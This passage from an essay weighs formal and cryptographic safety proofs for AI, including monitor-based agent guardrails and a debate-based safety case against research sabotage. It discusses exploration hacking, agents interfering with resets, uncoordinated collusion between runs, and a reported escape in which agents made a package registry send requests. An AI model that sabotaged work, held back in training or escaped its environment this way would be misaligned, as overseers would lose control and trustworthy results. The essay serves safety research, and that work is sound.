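Consistency is enough for the second condition because an unsafe program must have some specific run that violates the safety property. The axioms could prove what happens in that run, so if they also proved the program safe, they would be inconsistent. Gödel showed that no consistent system with enough arithmetic can prove its own consistency, so this condition always rests partly on trust. But every proof in the system depends on the same condition, and logicians have studied it for about a century.

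The fourth condition can fail even for the bank account. Many computers store a whole number in 32 bits, and adding 1 to a balance of 2,147,483,647 can then give −2,147,483,648. The proof is correct for ordinary whole numbers, but the machine uses 32-bit numbers, which have an upper limit.

Something similar happened in July. OpenAI's tests treated the package registry as a channel for downloads, but the agents could also make it send requests. Kang and Kim conclude that a safety proof based on the same model would have been valid and the agents would still have escaped. No theorem can establish the fourth condition, because someone has to compare the model with the actual machines. They have to repeat this for each new deployment, and an attacker will look for whatever they missed.

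### Two papers that invoke cryptography

Two proposals for controlling AI borrow the language of cryptographic security proofs. *Governable AI* assumes an AI system with infinite intelligence and the worst possible intentions, and states three premises:

- The AI system and the critical system it controls run on separate devices.
- The AI system can attack only through software and networks, not by interfering with hardware.
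- People can write safety rules that, if fully enforced, keep critical systems from threatening society.

The safety claim depends mostly on the third premise, which cryptography can't support. In the paper, people can update the rules, so the rules need to cover only current and near-future risks. That makes the premise easier to believe, but it also means the proof alone can't support a claim about the next thirty years.

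The paper also states that even an infinitely intelligent AI could break a cryptographic system only by trying every key. For a 256-bit key, this would take about 6 × 10^47 years, even with one powerful processor for every person on Earth. The paper's premises do not support the claim that trying every key is the only way, because there may be a shortcut. The AI system that weakened HAWK found one, and a quantum computer could use Shor's algorithm against factoring and elliptic curves, two of the paper's examples.

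In *Provably Secure Agent Guardrail*, Wu, Zhang and colleagues (2026) compare their work with the origins of public-key cryptography in 1976. They assume that every action of an AI agent passes through a monitor, that the agent can neither bypass the monitor nor tamper with it, and that fixed axioms define which states are safe. If the monitor also translates each action into logic correctly, no action it allows will break the axioms. The argument is valid, but it uses no hardness assumption or reduction to a hard problem. It also does not show that the axioms rule out everything harmful.

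Wu and colleagues also appeal to undecidability. They argue that because a neural network's behaviour is undecidable, a network that relies on training alone must be able to reach unsafe states under attack. That doesn't follow, because some particular systems can be safe even when the general question is undecidable.

### A safety case based on debate

A safety case is a structured argument, with evidence, that a system is safe enough for a particular use. It can combine theorems with experiments and expert judgement, so it can cover systems that lack a complete proof of safety. Several AI companies have committed to writing safety cases, or similar documents, for future models with dangerous capabilities.

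In *An alignment safety case sketch based on debate*, Buhl, Pfau and colleagues (2025) outline a safety case for an AI agent that does research inside an AI company. The main danger they consider is sabotage, such as faked results. The agent works in an offline data centre for perhaps 12 hours at a time, doing what would take a person one or two weeks. It then sends out a research paper, and the developers reset the data centre. The developers train the agent through debate and continue this training while it is in use.

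The argument has four main claims:

1. Training has reached an approximate equilibrium, in which neither debater could do much better by changing its strategy.
2. In any such equilibrium, the system gives wrong answers in at most a small share of cases.
3. Continued training keeps the error rate below a limit, ε, during use.
4. A system with that error rate cannot cause unacceptable harm.

The fourth claim is partly a calculation. Suppose sabotage takes at least ten bad actions, and the agent takes 1,000 actions per run with an error rate of 0.1%. If the errors are independent, the chance of ten or more in one run is about one in nine million. But an agent that behaved perfectly in 999 runs and took only bad actions in one would have the same average error rate. Buhl and colleagues use frequent retraining and resets to make coordinated sabotage harder. They acknowledge that the agent might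 interfere with the resets, and that separate runs might coordinate without communicating because they come from the same model.

The claims depend on several assumptions. Developers need a guarantee that the model is not exploration hacking, which means deliberately avoiding good strategies so that training does not reinforce them. As in prover-estimator debate, obfuscated arguments must not win, and conclusions must be stable under small changes in probability. Human judges must reward correct answers reliably enough. Finally, the setting must be one where a few mistakes do little damage.

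Buhl and colleagues left the evidence blank both for stability and for their claim that exploration hacking is the main obstacle to reaching the right equilibrium. They describe this claim as mostly a hunch, and they conclude that the argument "is not strong with current techniques". Their sketch is still useful because it shows which evidence is missing. *Clear, Compelling Arguments* (2026), from a research centre for safe AI, criticises alignment safety cases more broadly, finding significant limitations in how alignment researchers have adapted the methods of established safety engineering.

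### What makes an assumption trustworthy

Cryptographers can't prove their hardness assumptions either. In *On Cryptographic Assumptions and Challenges* (2003), Naor proposes judging an assumption by how easily someone could show that it is false. The best assumptions allow a public challenge, a short problem that is easy to generate and whose solution is easy to check. If the assumption is false, someone must be able to solve the challenge with high probability, and solving it must imply that the assumption is false.

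Suppose one large number in a million is easy to factor. A challenge to factor a single random number would almost never reveal this. Naor's challenge can instead be met by factoring any number in a large random set, which very probably includes an easy one.

Naor counts the assumptions behind reductions like Ajtai's among the best kind. For SWIFFT, a designer could pose a challenge by publishing many random functions and asking for a collision in any of them. Anyone could check an answer by computing two hashes. An assumption at the other extreme is that any program that outputs certain pairs of numbers must "know" the secret exponent that connects them. Naor has no challenge for it because it is unclear what would count as refuting it.

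*Cryptographic Assumptions* (Goldwasser and Kalai, 2015) adds that an assumption should be independent of the system that relies on it. Otherwise a proof may do little more than restate that the system is secure. The table applies these criteria to the assumptions in the debate safety case.

| Assumption | How precise it is | Who has tried to refute it | Whether people would notice if it were false |
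|---|---|---|---|
| Short vectors are hard to find in SWIFFT's ideal lattices. | A mathematical statement with an explicit approximation factor | Cryptographers for two decades, and recently AI systems | Yes, if the discoverer publishes the method |
| The model does not hold back in training. | No agreed measure | Few researchers so far | Perhaps not, because an unused strategy leaves no trace |
| False arguments do not win by being hard to check. | A theorem for one debate protocol, under stated conditions | Theorists, who found an error in an early version | Yes for an error in the proof, but perhaps not for a false argument that wins |
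| Conclusions are stable. | Precise in theory, but with no known test for real research questions | Almost nobody, on real questions | Often, because the protocol gives no answer to unstable questions |
| Human judges reward correct answers. | No agreed limit on their errors | Researchers running small debate experiments | Only where the correct answer is known |
| A few mistakes do little damage. | An estimate of how many bad actions serious harm would take | Nobody for this exact setup | Probably, but perhaps only after the harm |

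The assumption about exploration is the weakest by these criteria. It concerns strategies that a model could have used but did not, so it is hard to say what would refute it, as with Naor's secret exponent. It is also about one model and one training run, so each new model needs new evidence. By contrast, mathematicians can study short vectors without knowing about SWIFFT, and everything they learn applies to every system that uses the same assumption.

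Stability is a better assumption to rely on because its failure would make the protocol less useful but not less safe. Outsiders can also test parts of the last assumption, since an escape from a data centre is easy to recognise. The July breach shows that such assumptions can fail, although OpenAI's environment had some internet access and the data centre in the sketch has none.

An assumption that is easy to refute may still be false. If the Exponential Time Hypothesis were refuted, everyone who relied on it could find out within days. A false assumption about a model's training, however, could support safety cases for years before anyone noticed.

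### Harm and the physical world

All these proposals need a definition of harm, and most need a model of the world in which the harm would happen. Dickson (2024) argues in *Limitations on Formal Verification for AI Safety* that neither will be available soon for the most serious threats. Proofs apply to systems of symbols with fully stated rules, and nobody has such rules for biology or society.

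Dickson's main example is a machine that makes DNA and comes with a proof that its products are harmless. Dickson argues that to predict exactly how a new virus would affect someone, you would have to simulate the virus and a human body for years. In 2022 a leading simulation covered 20 minutes in the life of one very simple cell. A human body has about 36 trillion cells, most of them far more complex. *Formal Verification is Overrated*, a talk published by the research organisation FAR.AI, compares the task to "a thousand years of progress in microbiology". Other harms are hard even to define. A genuine photograph can mislead people when shown out of context, so a specification against misinformation can't simply require that every picture be authentic.

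Dickson also asks how you would know that a proof about a machine describes the machine in front of you. Cryptographic proofs can now show which AI model ran, which answers part of this question, but they do not cover the DNA machine's wiring or sensors.

Defenders of formal guarantees have three main replies. One is to prove narrower claims. Dalrymple and colleagues suggest DNA machines that provably cannot make certain listed pathogens, which requires no simulation of the human body. Such a proof is much more realistic, but it doesn't protect against pathogens missing from the list.

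Another reply is to make the model deliberately cautious, which can make a guarantee easier to prove but the system less useful. For example, a proof can allow for everything a pedestrian might do without a theory of human behaviour. If a self-driving car needs three seconds to stop, and a pedestrian can run at up to 5 metres a second in any direction, the proof has to treat anyone within 15 metres of the car's path as a possible collision. A car that followed this rule could hardly use a busy street.

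The third reply is to include the world model's own errors in the guarantee. Dalrymple and colleagues note that if the model is wrong with probability at most ε at each step, a plan that is safe in the model for n steps is safe in reality with probability at least (1 − ε)^n. This works well for short tasks. But if a system acts once a second and the error rate is one in a million, the guaranteed probability of safety falls to 50% after about eight days. Keeping it at 99% for thirty years would require an error rate below about one in 94 billion. Showing this by testing alone would take about 280 billion tests without an error. The real risk may be much smaller, since most errors in the model would do no harm, but that can't be assumed in the guarantee.

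Dalrymple and colleagues also argue that every approach to AI safety depends on beliefs about the world, and that a world model at least makes those beliefs explicit. This is an advantage because other people can then check them for mistakes. Omohundro, in a reply to *Limitations on Formal Verification for AI Safety*, accepts most of Dickson's specific points but draws different conclusions. One reason is that Omohundro expects much more powerful adversaries within a decade, which makes strong guarantees more valuable.

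A correct proof can leave out much of what could make a system fail. Before the Perseverance rover landed on Mars in 2021, engineers used a formal verification tool to check that the lander's software would not fail because of its own bugs. The proof did not cover the physical landing or a faulty transistor in the computer. SWIFFT's proof has no physical risks of this kind to leave out. Dickson reports that about half of all Mars missions have failed, and that one analysis attributes roughly 20% of the failure risk to software. If proofs had eliminated every software failure and left other risks unchanged, the failure rate would have fallen from 50% to 40%. To reach 10%, engineers would also have had to remove three-quarters of the remaining risk.
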